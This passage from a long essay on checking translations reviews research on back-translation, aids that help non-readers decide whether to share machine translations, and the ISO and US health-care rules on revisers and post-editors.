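So back-translation led to the removal of only 7 of the 29 problems, or 24%. If it exposed errors at that rate in the example with 1,000 sentences, an unflagged sentence would be wrong about 4.3% of the time, barely below the 5% for an unchecked sentence. This estimate probably understates how well back-translation exposes serious errors, because some of the 29 problems concerned wording rather than meaning, and a problem can be noticed but not properly corrected. Behr also favoured team translation beforehand. When she and Hanke presented their plan for an experiment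 of this kind, they said this was ideally the method they wanted to spread.

An earlier experiment reached a similar conclusion about the value of a committee. Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, produced four French translations of one English questionnaire, using back-translation, an expert committee, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people preferred the versions made with a committee. The researchers also randomly assigned the four versions to more than 4,000 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes. The patients' answers had much the same statistical structure across the four versions.

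Behr and Braun also found that most wording problems had little effect on answers. They tested 15 questions by giving different people different translations. Answers differed significantly on five questions, and Behr and Braun could clearly attribute only one of those differences to an error that back-translation had left in place. A mediocre check may therefore be enough for researchers who need an average from thousands of respondents, but not for the manager with the leaflet, because one missing "not" could harm a patient.

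Experience in individual projects also tends to favour committees. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, which adapted a questionnaire for Swedish doctors, reports that the expert committee, not the back-translation, found the problems of meaning. *Psychometric properties of the German version of Observer OPTION5* left out back-translation because it may not reveal the main discrepancies and doesn't explain their causes. *Forward and back is not enough*, on sleep questionnaires for children, recommends a team but keeps back-translation as one of the steps.

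Coulthard goes further and argues that competent specialist translators make back-translation unnecessary. He had two experienced translators each translate a health questionnaire into Brazilian Portuguese, then agree on a joint version. A back-translation of one of the drafts revealed no problem that the two hadn't already discussed, and missed many that they had. Coulthard calls this a demonstration rather than an experiment, which is fair, since it involved only two translators and he is a translator himself. His second demonstration failed to produce an acceptable translation because one of the translators was not competent or not professional, which he takes as further evidence that expertise is essential. But it also shows why people want back-translation, since a client who can't read Portuguese may not be able to tell an expert from someone who claims to be one.

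### Early doubts about machine round trips

Somers tested whether people could choose between free translation websites by having each one translate a text and then translate it back. He used four texts of about 100 sentences each, from tourist websites and the European Parliament. Five programs translated each text between English and French or German, then back again, producing 20 pairs of forward translations and back-translations. He automatically scored each forward translation against a human translation and each back-translation against the original text.

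If the round trip were a good guide to the quality of the forward translation, programs with better forward scores would also have better return scores. With BLEU, there was almost no correlation between the two (−0.04). With the F-score, another measure of shared words, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers considered far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the program with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

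He then compared three difficult texts, including a parliamentary debate, with three easy ones, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* and a set of weather forecasts. The program translated the easy texts much better, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six, so a user could not have told from the scores which texts the program translated well.

Somers attributes this to how the programs worked. When they couldn't analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and translating it back the same way mostly recovered the original words. Poor translations could therefore get high round-trip scores. One sentence came back containing the phrase "that the courts it released have has cleans made", yet it would have scored 0.59 on a BLEU scale from 0 to 1.

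A person would have seen at once that this was nonsense, so the automatic scores may make the round trip look less useful than it was. Somers acknowledges this and suggests repeating the experiments with human ratings. His conclusion may also not hold for newer systems. In 2023, researchers found that round trips through neural systems could predict translation quality well, and they attributed the earlier failures to statistical systems copying words they couldn't translate. However, a score that ranks systems correctly over a long text can still be wrong about the one sentence a user wants to send.

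### More confidence without better translations

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested what people do with a back-translation. They showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Each participant wrote the message in their own English words, and neural systems translated it into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword the English until they were satisfied, then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5.

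For each message, the software randomly chose one of four translation systems, three for Czech and one for Estonian. It also chose which aids to display: a back-translation, highlights on words that the system might have mistranslated, suggested paraphrases of the English, or some combination of these. The participants completed 2,486 messages, about 48 each. Twelve native speakers of Czech and three of Estonian rated the results for meaning and fluency, also from 1 to 5.

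Back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points (p < 0.0001). The translations were slightly better with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with overall quality (0.14), so participants had little idea which of their messages were translated well.

Rewording the English sometimes fixed the translation. One participant wrote "Why was I not able to make a payment by mobile?", but the Czech translation was about being unable to pay for a mobile. Changing "by mobile" to "from my mobile" fixed it. Another participant had a good translation of a question about what to do if "my ID has expired", but changed "has expired" to "is out of date", and the Czech then meant that the card had become obsolete.

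The ratings of earlier drafts help explain why quality barely improved. When participants reworded a complete message with only the back-translation as a guide, the translation's fidelity to what they had typed rose by an average of 0.33 points. But what they had typed became less faithful to the message in the screenshot, by 0.24 points. The translation's fidelity to the intended message rose by only 0.10 points, which was not significant. Participants seem to have made their English easier to translate partly by changing what it said. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the raters may also have been strict about harmless rewording.

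The added confidence may have been justified. The average translation scored 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality, while average confidence was only 3.59, so some participants may have been too cautious without the back-translation. It matters more whether back-translation made them confident about the messages that were translated well. Zouhar and colleagues report the correlation between confidence and quality only for all conditions together, so their results don't show whether it did.

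Speed also seems to have affected confidence. One of the Czech systems was a faster, simplified copy of the best one. Its translations had lower ratings for overall quality (4.19 against 4.33), but participants trusted it just as much. Zouhar and colleagues think its speed may have made up for its lower quality.

### Round trips with language models

Language models could make hidden errors more common, because they are good at working out what a garbled sentence was supposed to mean. Brislin worried about this ability in human back-translators. When people ask a chatbot for a translation and then a back-translation in the same conversation, the chatbot also has the original text, so the back-translation is not blind.

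Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, give reason to worry about relying on back-translation. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate to translate parts of two questionnaires for surgery patients from English into six languages. They then used the same programs to translate these versions, along with existing human translations, back into English. They compared each back-translation with the original using METEOR, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts matching words and synonyms.

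| Who translated the questions | Average round-trip score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 |
| Google Translate | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 |
| Human translators | 0.76 |

The human translations had the lowest average round-trip score, although Lu and colleagues had used them as the standard for judging the machines' forward translations. Someone who chose a translation by that score would have rejected them. One likely reason for the low score is that the human translators moved further from the English wording to suit patients, while the programs stayed closer to it, which made their translations easier to reverse. But METEOR also penalises good paraphrases, and no people rated these translations, so the scores don't show which ones patients would have understood best.

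The round-trip scores were also much higher than the forward scores in every language. GPT-4's Arabic translations, for example, scored only 0.31 when compared with the human ones. They may have been poor, or good but worded differently. A user who reads no Arabic couldn't have told which, even with a reassuring back-translation. The models in this study are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current ones translate, but a close match between a back-translation and the original is still hard to interpret.

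### Where the skill went

In a survey project, the researcher who compares the English original with the back-translation doesn't need to know the target language. But the comparison is useful only because the project has paid a second translator to read the translation closely and write down in English what it says, including its mistakes. Behr and Hanke instruct back-translators to document the text without improving it. This can be hard for good translators, who are used to making sense of awkward sentences.

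The same back-translator could instead have compared the translation with the original and reported the errors directly. That would have avoided false alarms introduced by translating back, and given the back-translator a better chance of noticing a word like *depressiv*. The best argument for back-translation is that the researcher can inspect the result. A researcher who can't read the translation has to take a reviser's word that it is fine, but if a back-translation has "election campaigning" in a question about charities, the researcher can ask about that phrase.

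When a program does the back-translation, nobody competent to translate reads any of the text. The participants in Zouhar and colleagues' study became more confident because a program had produced English that resembled their own. They could not know how often the program would have produced similar English from an incorrect Czech translation.

A company that relies on machine back-translation could test how often it reveals errors. A bilingual person could collect 200 of the system's own errors, have the system translate those sentences back, and count how many of the errors an English reader notices. Planted errors would probably be easier to notice, because the system wouldn't make the same mistakes when translating back. If readers noticed about 70% of the errors, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly six percentage points. The company would still need someone who can check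 a translation, but only once for each language and version of the system, instead of for every message.

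## Quality scores, explanations and questions for users who cannot read the translation

Suppose someone reads official health advice in English and wants to pass it on to a neighbour who reads only Spanish. A program translates it, but the sender can't read or correct the Spanish version. They can only send it now or hold it back until someone who knows both languages has looked at it. A bad translation could mislead the neighbour, but holding back a good one leaves the neighbour without the advice.

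Researchers measure such choices in two ways. Decision accuracy is the share of translations about which the person decided correctly. If half the translations in a test are good enough to send, someone who sends everything and someone who sends nothing both score 50%. Appropriate reliance means accepting a translation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and researchers often take into account how sure the person was. In confidence-weighted accuracy, each right decision adds the person's confidence (from 1 to 5) divided by 5, and each wrong decision subtracts it. Someone who decides correctly about three translations with confidence 5, 3 and 2, and wrongly about a fourth with confidence 4, scores:

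(5/5 + 3/5 + 2/5 − 4/5) / 4 = 0.3

If the same person had been unsure about the wrong decision, with a confidence of 1, the score would be 0.45.

### Four aids for sharing a Spanish translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, gave this decision to 73 fluent English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 advice with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual's review. After each decision, they saw the same sentence again with one of four aids, and could change their minds. Each aid went to 18 people:

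- highlights on Spanish words that xCOMET, a quality-estimation model, had marked as errors, coloured by severity;
- an explanation of at most two sentences in which Llama 3, a language model, assessed the translation;
- a back-translation by Google Translate;
- a table of questions about the English sentence, with one set of answers based on the English and another based on the back-translation.

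The researchers had used GPT-4o to plant errors in existing translations. The majority vote of five bilingual judges served as the right answer for each sentence. Ten translations were good enough to share, including five with harmless faults such as a misspelling. Nearly all of the other ten changed, omitted or added something important.

The table shows the results before and after participants saw the aid. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts of how participants changed their decisions.

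| Aid | Right decisions | Bad translations shared | Good translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 53% → 46% | 27% → 25% |
| Explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 47% → 32% | 27% → 31% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 49% → 38% | 31% → 19% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 46% → 31% | 22% → 15% |

Without an aid, participants did only a little better than chance. Every aid except highlights improved their decisions significantly. People with tables ended up with the highest accuracy, but they had also started with the highest. People with back-translations improved slightly more, though Ki and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups.

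Their comparisons between aids also seem to treat the 360 answers in each group as independent, although only 18 people gave them. If each person counts once, the tables' lead over highlights is still significant (p ≈ 0.04), but their lead over explanations is not (p ≈ 0.15).

Explanations reduced the sharing of bad translations about as much as tables did but, unlike tables, also led people to hold back more good translations than before. People with explanations changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for people with back-translations or tables. Yet all three groups rated their aid equally helpful, averaging 4.39 out of 5.

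Highlights probably failed because they marked words that the participants couldn't read, which is why one participant called them useless. The professionals in van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment corrected more planted errors with highlights, but they could read the words and compare them with the source.

### How the question-and-answer tables work

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe how software makes the tables:

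1. GPT-4o splits the English sentence into short facts, and another model discards any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. Llama 3 writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts.
3. Llama 3 answers the questions from the English sentence.
4. Google Translate translates the Spanish back into English, and Llama 3 answers the same questions from this back-translation.
5. The user sees both answers to each question, in orange if they are the same or nearly the same, and in blue if they differ.

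For "Do not take these tablets with food", a good question would be "Should you take these tablets with food?" If the Spanish translation omitted the "not", the table would show "No" beside "Yes", which is harder to overlook than a missing word in a back-translated sentence.

The tables depend on the questions, which can miss errors. One example that the researchers give the model is a sentence about the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic on 11 March 2020, with two sample questions, "What was declared on 11 March 2020?" and "Who declared it a pandemic?" If a translation changed the date to 11 May, both pairs of answers could still match, because neither question asks for the date. The questions also come only from the English sentence, so they may not cover something the translation added.

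Comparing answers can also miss errors and raise false alarms. In trials on planted errors in five languages, about 38% of answers still matched exactly after an error had changed the translation's meaning, presumably in part because some questions were about other parts of the sentence. When the only error was a misspelling, 32% of answers failed to match. The tables for users apply a more lenient test, which should reduce these false alarms.

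Another weakness is that the back-translation can restore the original meaning by accident, as when "tit for tat" came back intact from meaningless Portuguese. Both answers then match despite the error. Ki and colleagues assume that a good translation system will rarely hide errors like this, and will at worst introduce new ones. Their experiment with users couldn't test this assumption properly, because GPT-4o had inserted the errors and a different system translated them back. Google Translate might hide more of its own errors.

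### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used naturally occurring errors. They took 28 English sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, which explain a patient's diagnosis, medicines and follow-up care, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. They deliberately chose sentences that were likely to cause trouble. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and considered nine to carry at least a moderate clinical risk.

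Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation by Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a label based on a quality-estimation model's score. The label stated that the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.

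The labels improved reliance overall. Average confidence-weighted accuracy (the maximum is apparently 100) rose from 11.2 to 19.6 in the group with labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 in the group with back-translations. But back-translation was much better on the riskiest translations. The table covers six of the nine risky translations and shows how many physicians made the right decision about each.

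| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining of the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

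The averages for these six are 87% with back-translation and 46% with labels. Google Translate had translated in both directions, so this is some evidence against the worry that a system's errors won't show up in its own back-translation. But back-translation didn't always help. For a sentence about avoiding certain painkillers, whose translation posed a mild risk, only 31% of the physicians who saw it decided correctly.

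The quality-estimation model had rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent, so the labels were partly at fault. But physicians who handed over only the translations labelled as consistent would have held back the other seven. Five of those seven had the middle label, that the translation "retains most of the meaning", which many physicians probably found good enough, although it isn't when the missing part is the dose.

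Back-translation didn't raise the overall score because physicians who saw it did worse on adequate translations than those who saw labels. In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, back-translation made people hold back fewer good translations. The Chinese back-translations may have been more awkward, or the physicians may have been more cautious because they imagined a patient. The physicians also rated their confidence in Google Translate for clinical work at only 1.6 out of 5, and low confidence limits how much a right decision can add to the score.

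Which aid is better therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does. In a hospital where an interpreter can translate the instructions within the hour, holding back a good translation does little harm, so back-translation looks preferable. If no interpreter is available, holding back a good translation may mean the patient goes home with nothing in writing.

Both experiments contained far more bad translations than users would normally see. According to earlier research cited by Mehandru and colleagues, about 2% of the sentences Google translated into Spanish from discharge instructions risked significant harm, and about 8% of those it translated into Chinese. If 20 of 1,000 Spanish sentences were bad, and users with question-and-answer tables decided as they did in the experiment, they would share about 6 of the bad sentences and send the other 14 for review, along with about 148 good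 ones. Only about one in twelve of the sentences sent for review would be bad.

### People who receive a translated message

A person who receives a translated message, by contrast, can read the translation but not the source text. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied this situation with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker trace a lost item. They saw her Spanish messages with English translations, judged whether each translation seemed correct, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. After each choice, they learned whether it was right. The first and last of the four translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors.

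In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", and the pictures showed a floor covered in writing and a wall of sticky notes. Someone who relied on the English would choose the picture of the sticky notes.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors, and misleading translations did not lead them to worse choices. The 353 with some Spanish noticed fluency errors but not accuracy errors. The 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice either, even in English as odd as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room". That result is surprising because English speakers had noticed such errors when the researchers tested the materials. But only about 20 people without Spanish saw each type of error, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

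Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language over-rely on translations because they cannot evaluate them, not because they are confident that the translations are right. The experiment probably exaggerates this over-reliance, because visitors had to choose a picture and couldn't ask the woman what she meant. Even for a visitor who doubted the English, following it may have been more sensible than guessing.

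After being misled, more people said they compared the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those who knew little Spanish. Visitors who had seen fluency errors (awkward but harmless English) were about as unwilling to use the translator again as those misled by accuracy errors.

People can ask questions in an ordinary conversation, but they often don't. Robertson and Díaz (*Understanding and Being Understood*, 2022) observed 19 text chats in which people played roles such as tenant and landlord. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, and each saw only Google Translate's translation of the other's messages. About 38% of the messages caused some miscommunication or needed correction afterwards.

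Participants treated fluent wording and a natural flow of conversation as signs of accuracy. When a message confused them, they most often ignored the confusing part. Robertson and Díaz recorded this 60 times, compared with 21 guesses at the meaning and 20 requests for clarification. Some participants also blamed their partner for the machine's mistakes. An Igbo speaker playing a tenant asked politely when someone could fix the ceiling, but the translation read "Please hurry up", and the person playing the landlord took this as the tenant's own tone.

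Neither person noticed the most worrying misunderstanding. A participant playing a parent wrote that one of the children had a cashew allergy, and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an adrenaline injector. The Igbo translation made the participant playing the nanny think the child was stubborn. He replied that he could handle the children, and the parent took this as a yes. He later told the researchers that he had understood everything, and realized his mistake only when he saw the transcript.

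The answer gave the parent a kind of check, because a mistranslated question often leads to an irrelevant answer, but this one happened to fit both meanings. A more specific question, such as what the nanny would do if the child ate a cashew, would have been much harder to answer convincingly by accident. Doctors use a similar technique called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain instructions in their own words.

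### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia has editions in over 340 languages, and people can add machine-translated articles to an edition they can't read. When Kenneth Wehr took over managing the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025).

Wikimedia's Language Committee has since accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. A committee member explained in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

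The problem also affects other languages. Volunteers working on editions in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that an estimated 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. An uncorrected translation isn't necessarily bad, but people who could judge the Greenlandic text concluded that much of it was nonsense. It had stayed online for years because hardly any such people were there to read it.

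404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted some paid contributors after finding errors in their AI translations. Some translations had swapped sources or added sentences without a source. Editors can find some of these errors by checking the references, which takes less language skill than comparing the translation with the original.

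The aids in the experiments above might not have saved the Greenlandic edition, because they depend on software that can process the target language well. For a language with little training text, the back-translation or quality score may be as unreliable as the translation.

### What the sender is checking

A sender who compares an English sentence with a back-translation, or reads two columns of English answers, is checking a second machine's output rather than the Spanish or Chinese text itself, and can't tell whether that output reflects the text accurately.

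The aids differ in how much they leave to the sender's judgement. A sender who cannot read the translation can do little with a quality label or an explanation except believe or ignore it. A back-translation or a table shows the sender what may have changed, and the sender can decide whether it matters. A participant in the Spanish experiment valued the tables for showing small differences, such as "mild" in one answer and "severe" in the other. A physician who knows no Chinese can recognise a dangerous change in a dose, because this takes medical knowledge rather than skill in translation. That may explain why back-translation helped physicians most with the riskiest sentences.

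Comparing checkers' decisions with those of bilinguals tests the claim that a checker with the right aids needs none of a translator's skills. In the Spanish experiment, an average of 80% of the bilingual judges agreed with the majority that a bad translation needed review, so a single bilingual would have shared about 20% of the bad translations. People with question-and-answer tables shared 31%. The gap was wider for the good translations. The bilinguals unanimously accepted these, while people with tables held back 15%.

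This comparison favours the bilinguals, because their votes determined the right answers and the researchers chose sentences on which the bilinguals largely agreed. Still, people who knew almost no Spanish came fairly close to a single bilingual at stopping bad translations, at least when a different system had produced the errors. When they stopped one, they needed a bilingual to find out what was wrong and correct it.

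## What standards and laws require of revisers and post-editors

A buyer who can't read a translation can't easily judge the person who checked it either. Standards bodies try to help by specifying who may check a translation, what the checker must compare, and how many people must be involved. A US health-care regulation sets similar requirements. Most of these rules require checkers to be able to translate, on the assumption that checking a translation takes the skill to produce one.

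### Human translations: a translator and a reviser

From 2006, the European standard EN 15038 required agencies that followed it to have every translation revised by a second person with the same competences as a translator. But it called for comparing the translation with the source text only as far as the project required. Robert, of the Antwerp group, notes that this left it unclear whether revisers had to compare the two texts.

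ISO 17100, the international standard that took over from EN 15038 in 2015, removed the doubt by defining revision as a bilingual examination of the translation against the source. Suppose an agency follows it when translating the leaflet that warns "Do not take these tablets with food" into Portuguese:

1. A translator translates the leaflet and checks their own work.
2. A reviser compares the Portuguese with the English and corrects any errors, or has the translator correct them.
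3. A project manager confirms that the job meets the client's specifications and delivers it.

Two people are therefore supposed to look at the English, and either could catch a missing "not". The client can also order a review by a subject specialist, but the standard doesn't require one.

ISO 17100 requires translators to have six competences. They must be able to translate, know both languages, do research, understand both cultures, use the necessary technology and know the subject. Revisers need all six, plus "translation and/or revision experience in the domain under consideration". The standard therefore treats a reviser as a translator with some extra experience. A rule based on Hansen's model, which keeps translation and revision skills largely separate, would be different.

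The agency must also hold documents showing that each translator and reviser has qualified by one of three routes: a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. EN 15038 had only recommended these routes. In the one amendment since then, ISO (2015) deleted three notes from the clause on translators' qualifications but did not change the routes.

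### Machine translations: one post-editor

ISO 17100 does not cover machine translation followed by post-editing. For that, ISO (2017) published a separate standard, ISO 18587, which applies to full post-editing and gives the post-editor three tasks:

1. Read the machine's draft and judge whether it needs rewording.
2. Use the source text as a reference to understand the draft and, where necessary, correct it.
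3. Produce the final text, either from parts of the draft or by translating afresh.

The first competence the standard requires of post-editors is the ability to translate, which includes solving problems in understanding the source and writing the target text. This requirement follows from the job the standard describes, since a post-editor may have to translate a passage afresh. The standard does not address dividing the job between one person who finds errors and another who repairs them.

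An unsigned guide for translation companies, *ISO 18587*, lists the routes by which post-editors can qualify. They are close to those for translators:

| | Translators and revisers (ISO 17100) | Post-editors (ISO 18587) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant degree | Translation | Languages or linguistics, with significant translation training |
| Degree in another field | Plus two years of translating | Plus two years of translating or post-editing |
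| No degree | Five years of translating | Five years of translating or post-editing |

The words "or post-editing" loosen the rule, because a person who has corrected machine output for five years but never translated a whole text has the required experience. The company must still make sure that this person can translate, but the standard doesn't prescribe a test. As more people start their careers as post-editors, experience will become weaker evidence that someone can translate.

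ISO 18587 does not require a second reader. The company must verify the final text against the project specifications before delivery, but ISO defines verification as confirmation by a project manager, who may not know either language. If a machine drafts the Portuguese leaflet, the post-editor may be the only person who compares it with the English. Yet the result is supposed to be comparable to a human translation, which ISO 17100 requires two people to check against the source.

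One defence of this difference is that the machine does the translating, so the post-editor already serves as the reviser. That would be more convincing if post-editors always compared the texts as closely as a reviser must. The standard does require the final text to correspond to the source, but a post-editor who treats the English merely as "a reference" may look at it only when the Portuguese seems odd. A Portuguese sentence meaning "Take these tablets with food" wouldn't seem odd, even if it mistranslated the English.

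ISO justifies the need for human translators in the standard's introduction by stating that no machine translation system produces output equal to a human translation. This was fair in 2017, but by 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the human translation in ten language pairs in the WMT competition. Better drafts weaken the argument that a translator must rewrite every text, but the case for comparing the draft with the source remains as strong, because nobody can see many of a good draft's errors without the source.

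### The standards under revision

According to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, a briefing for the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), a British trade body, ISO's members reviewed the post-editing standard in 2022 and decided not to change it. The experts involved began a revision anyway in October 2023, because machine translation had become so common, and expected to publish it in October 2026.

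That date has slipped. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published a draft on 11 September and is accepting comments until 11 November. In early October, ISO still listed the 2017 edition as the published one, due for revision.

The draft's new title, *Post-editing of non-human translation output*, is meant to cover language models as well as dedicated translation systems. The title was already on the ISO draft that closed for comment in March 2026, although Crossley had reported that the experts gave up this idea because ISO didn't allow them to change the title and scope of an existing standard. The 2017 edition covers "full, human post-editing", while the new scope, as given in BSI's *BS ISO 18587*, leaves out "full". Crossley explains that the client's specifications will guide the level of post-editing, with more attention to risk.

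The requirement for qualified post-editors remains. Crossley writes that the revision reinforces it, and the draft's table of contents, published by DIN, lists separate clauses on post-editors' qualifications and competences. Neither source mentions a new route for people who can find errors but have no background in translation or post-editing. The conditions could still change before the final version is published.

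The contents list also has a clause on revision among the production steps, which the 2017 edition lacks. The clause could require a second reader, or only explain what to do when a client pays for one. Two appendices are new, one with questions for deciding whether a text is suitable for machine translation and one on automatic quality estimation. The guidance on quality estimation could matter as much as the rules on qualifications, because companies use these estimates to decide which passages a person checks.

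The revision of ISO 17100 is at an earlier stage. ISO registered the project in July 2025, and a working group has prepared a draft. In May 2026, ATC (2026) reported that both standards were changing to reflect the use of AI. Balbo, in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, lists the main disputes:

- whether post-editing counts as revision, or as a first translation that still needs revising;
- whether the qualification rules are too European and unsuited to languages with fewer resources;
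- whether to merge the two standards, since translators now often work with machine suggestions anyway.

Whether post-editing counts as revision or translation could considerably change the cost of a post-edited text. If it counts as revision, one person is enough, but if it counts as translation, a company needs two people.

### A legal rule in American health care

ISO standards are voluntary, but American hospitals that receive federal money must comply with Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued new regulations under it that require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.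 Discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions, and often all three.

The regulations define a qualified translator by ability and conduct. The person must follow accepted ethical principles such as confidentiality, must have shown that they can read and write both languages well, and must be able to translate accurately and impartially without adding or omitting anything. They don't need a degree or a minimum number of years' experience, and a translation degree alone doesn't qualify them. A bilingual nurse who meets these requirements could therefore review a leaflet.

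This puts into law the strict claim that checking a translation requires the skill to produce one. A hospital can't replace the reviewer with an aid for people who don't read the language. The physicians who used back-translations to judge Chinese discharge instructions would not count as qualified translators, however good their decisions. But the regulations do not prescribe a method of review, so a qualified translator who reads only the Chinese, without comparing it with the original, might comply and still miss a wrong dose.

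The rule is still in force. In March 2025, President Trump revoked an older executive order on language access, but this didn't repeal the 2024 regulations, because they rest on a statute. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulations' provisions on gender identity but left those on translation in place. The department could change the rule by issuing new regulations.

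### Whether revisers need to compare the texts

These rules require that a second person check the translation, that this person be able to translate, and that they compare the translation with the source. Experiments can test each requirement separately.

Robert studied the first of these because EN 15038 was unclear about it. In a work that is also called *Translation Revision*, she describes experiments with 16 professional revisers who worked under four procedures:

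- reading only the translation, and turning to the source if a passage seemed wrong;
- comparing the translation with the source;
- comparing the two, then reading the translation again on its own;
- reading the translation on its own, then comparing the two.

She measured the quality of the revised texts, the time taken and the revisers' potential to detect errors, and recorded their keystrokes and what they said while working. Every reviser used every procedure, so the results don't depend on which revisers were more skilled.

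In *Selecting a translation revision procedure*, Robert and Van Waes (2014) analysed the experiments and found that reading only the translation led to poorer revisions than procedures that included a comparison with the source text. An extra reading before or after the comparison brought no clear benefit. These findings support ISO 17100's definition of revision. They also suggest that a company with a limited budget should pay for one careful comparison before paying for another read-through.

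Nitzke's post-editors left about seven times as many content errors when they couldn't see the source. Robert's revisers could still look at the source when something bothered them, so not comparing the texts probably affected them less. But a reviser who checks the source only for suspicious passages is no more likely to catch an error that looks normal than one who has no source.

The order in which revisers read may matter too. In Ipsen and Dam's study of nine revisers, *Translation Revision* (2016), those who detected the most errors all consistently started with the translation. This is possibly because a reviser who reads the source first knows what the translation is supposed to mean and may read that meaning into a faulty sentence, while one who starts with the translation has to understand it as its readers will.

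This finding fits the order of tasks in ISO 18587, which also has the post-editor read the draft first. But the nine revisers chose their own procedures, and those who started from the translation may have been better revisers. To find out whether the order helps, an experimenter would have to assign which text people read first, as Robert did with her procedures.

### What a second reader adds

A second reader will catch some errors that the first one missed, but probably fewer than simple arithmetic suggests. Take a machine draft with 16 serious errors. In van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, professional translators without highlights corrected 62.5% of such errors, so a post-editor working at that rate would leave six. If a second reader were equally good and missed errors independently of the first, about two would remain:

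16 × 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 2.3

The second person's misses are probably not independent of the first's, because an error that one careful reader overlooked is usually harder to notice than the average error. In Temizöz's experiment, translators and engineers who revised each other's post-edited texts removed only about a third of the remaining error points when each repeated error counted once. If a second reader removed a third of the six serious errors, four would remain instead of two.

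Revisers also change passages that were right. The Antwerp students each introduced about two new errors when they revised a human translation, though they were working into their second language and professionals would probably introduce fewer. A company deciding whether revision is worth its cost has to count these errors as well as those the reviser removes.

The benefit should be greatest when the two readers have different weaknesses. Some of Temizöz's engineers removed most of the wrong terms that translators had left, while a second translator with no knowledge of cars might have removed none. ISO 17100 partly allows for this by requiring the reviser to have experience of the subject. But it also requires the reviser to have the same kinds of qualifications as the translator, so it tends to pair people who may overlook the same errors. Review by a subject specialist, who would be more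 likely to notice different errors, is optional.

### Whether the reviser needs a translator's qualification

The experiments on revision procedures are almost no help in assessing this requirement, because they didn't compare translators with other bilinguals. Robert's participants were professional revisers, and Künzli had ten professional translators revise a legal text. Such studies can show that qualified people miss errors or work better with one procedure than another, but not what an unqualified person would have done.

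Other experiments support part of the rule. Among the Antwerp students, the better translators were clearly better at repairing DeepL's errors but not clearly better at finding them. There is therefore a good case for using someone who translates well when the post-editor must deliver a finished text, as ISO 18587 requires, but a weaker one when the person only marks passages for someone else to correct.

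It is also unclear how well a degree or years of experience identify the right people. Most of those who passed on Temizöz's stricter count were engineers who regularly translated at work. Under the current rules, an engineer needs the equivalent of two years of full-time translating or post-editing, which would take ten years at one day a week. One of the translators who failed had three translation degrees and would have qualified immediately, although a company following the standards would also have to consider whether that person knew enough about cars.

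A standards body could exclude fewer good checkers and admit fewer poor ones if it also let candidates qualify through a practical test. Candidates would compare several drafts with their sources, mark and correct the errors, and lose points for damaging good passages. The American regulations allow such a test because they require ability rather than a particular document.

### Whether the rules record experience or protect a profession

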